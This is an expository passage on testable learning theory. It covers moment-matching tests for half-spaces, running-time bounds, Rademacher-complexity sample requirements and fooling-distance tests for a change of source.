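Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed *testable learning*, in which a learner comes with a test that checks only what the learner's guarantee needs. For every source, the probability that the test accepts and the learner returns a function with error above L*(H) + ε must be low. If the inputs have the assumed distribution, the test must accept with high probability. It may reject other sources, including some on which the learner would have succeeded.

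For half-spaces with Gaussian inputs, their test compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the inputs, with the values a Gaussian would give. They proved that if enough moments match, polynomials approximate half-spaces well on the actual inputs, and a standard learning method then works. The work required grows with the number of moments, and 100 inputs already give about 4.6 million of degree four or less. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, lowered the degree required, so testing adds little to the work of learning half-spaces, though it adds a great deal for other problems.

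| Class and assumed inputs | Running time of a known learner without a test | Running time with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, Gaussian | n^Õ(1/ε²) | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Convex sets, Gaussian | n^Õ(√n/ε⁴) | At least 2^Ω(n) |
| Monotone functions, uniform binary | 2^Õ(√n/ε²) | At least 2^Ω(n) |

Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, and Ω(n) means at least a constant times n. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved both lower bounds, which apply to every possible test for those two problems. For half-spaces, *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gives the first methods that run in time polynomial in all the quantities involved.

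Gollakota and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for testable learning depends on the class's Rademacher complexity R_m, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on m typical inputs. R_m ranges from near 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect fit. If R_m is at most ε/5, then m examples plus a constant times 1/ε² are enough. If R_M is still at least 5ε for some larger number of examples M, every testable learner needs at least about √M examples.

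The proof of the lower bound uses a fixed list of M randomly labelled inputs, much like the proof by Müller and colleagues about the lowest error in a class. A sample of far fewer than √M examples from the list looks like one from the assumed distribution with random labels, so the test has to accept it. The learner's function is then wrong about half the time on the list, although L*(H) is well below 0.5. If a class of large networks can fit random labels on 10 billion typical inputs, a testable learner for it needs on the order of 100,000 examples or more. Ordinary learning under a trusted assumption can need far fewer, because the assumption rules out such lists.

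A testable learner certifies that its function's error is close to the lowest in its class, but not that the error is low. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are coin tosses, it accepts and correctly returns a function with an error of 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues point out that held-out data can show whether the error is low, but not whether it is close to the lowest in the class. Certifying both therefore requires the learner's test and some held-out labels.

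Bun and colleagues apply the same idea to a change of source. If two sources share a target and give nearly the same probability to each set of inputs that a function in the class mislabels, then every function in the class has nearly the same error on both. They measure this with the *fooling distance*, the largest difference in average value between two distributions for any function in a chosen class. Testing it takes on the order of d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d. For half-spaces with 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 examples, compared with 10¹⁵ for total variation distance. Such a test could confirm that the patients at two clinics have similar symptoms, but it couldn't detect that the same symptoms indicate a different illness at the second clinic, which would still have to confirm some diagnoses.
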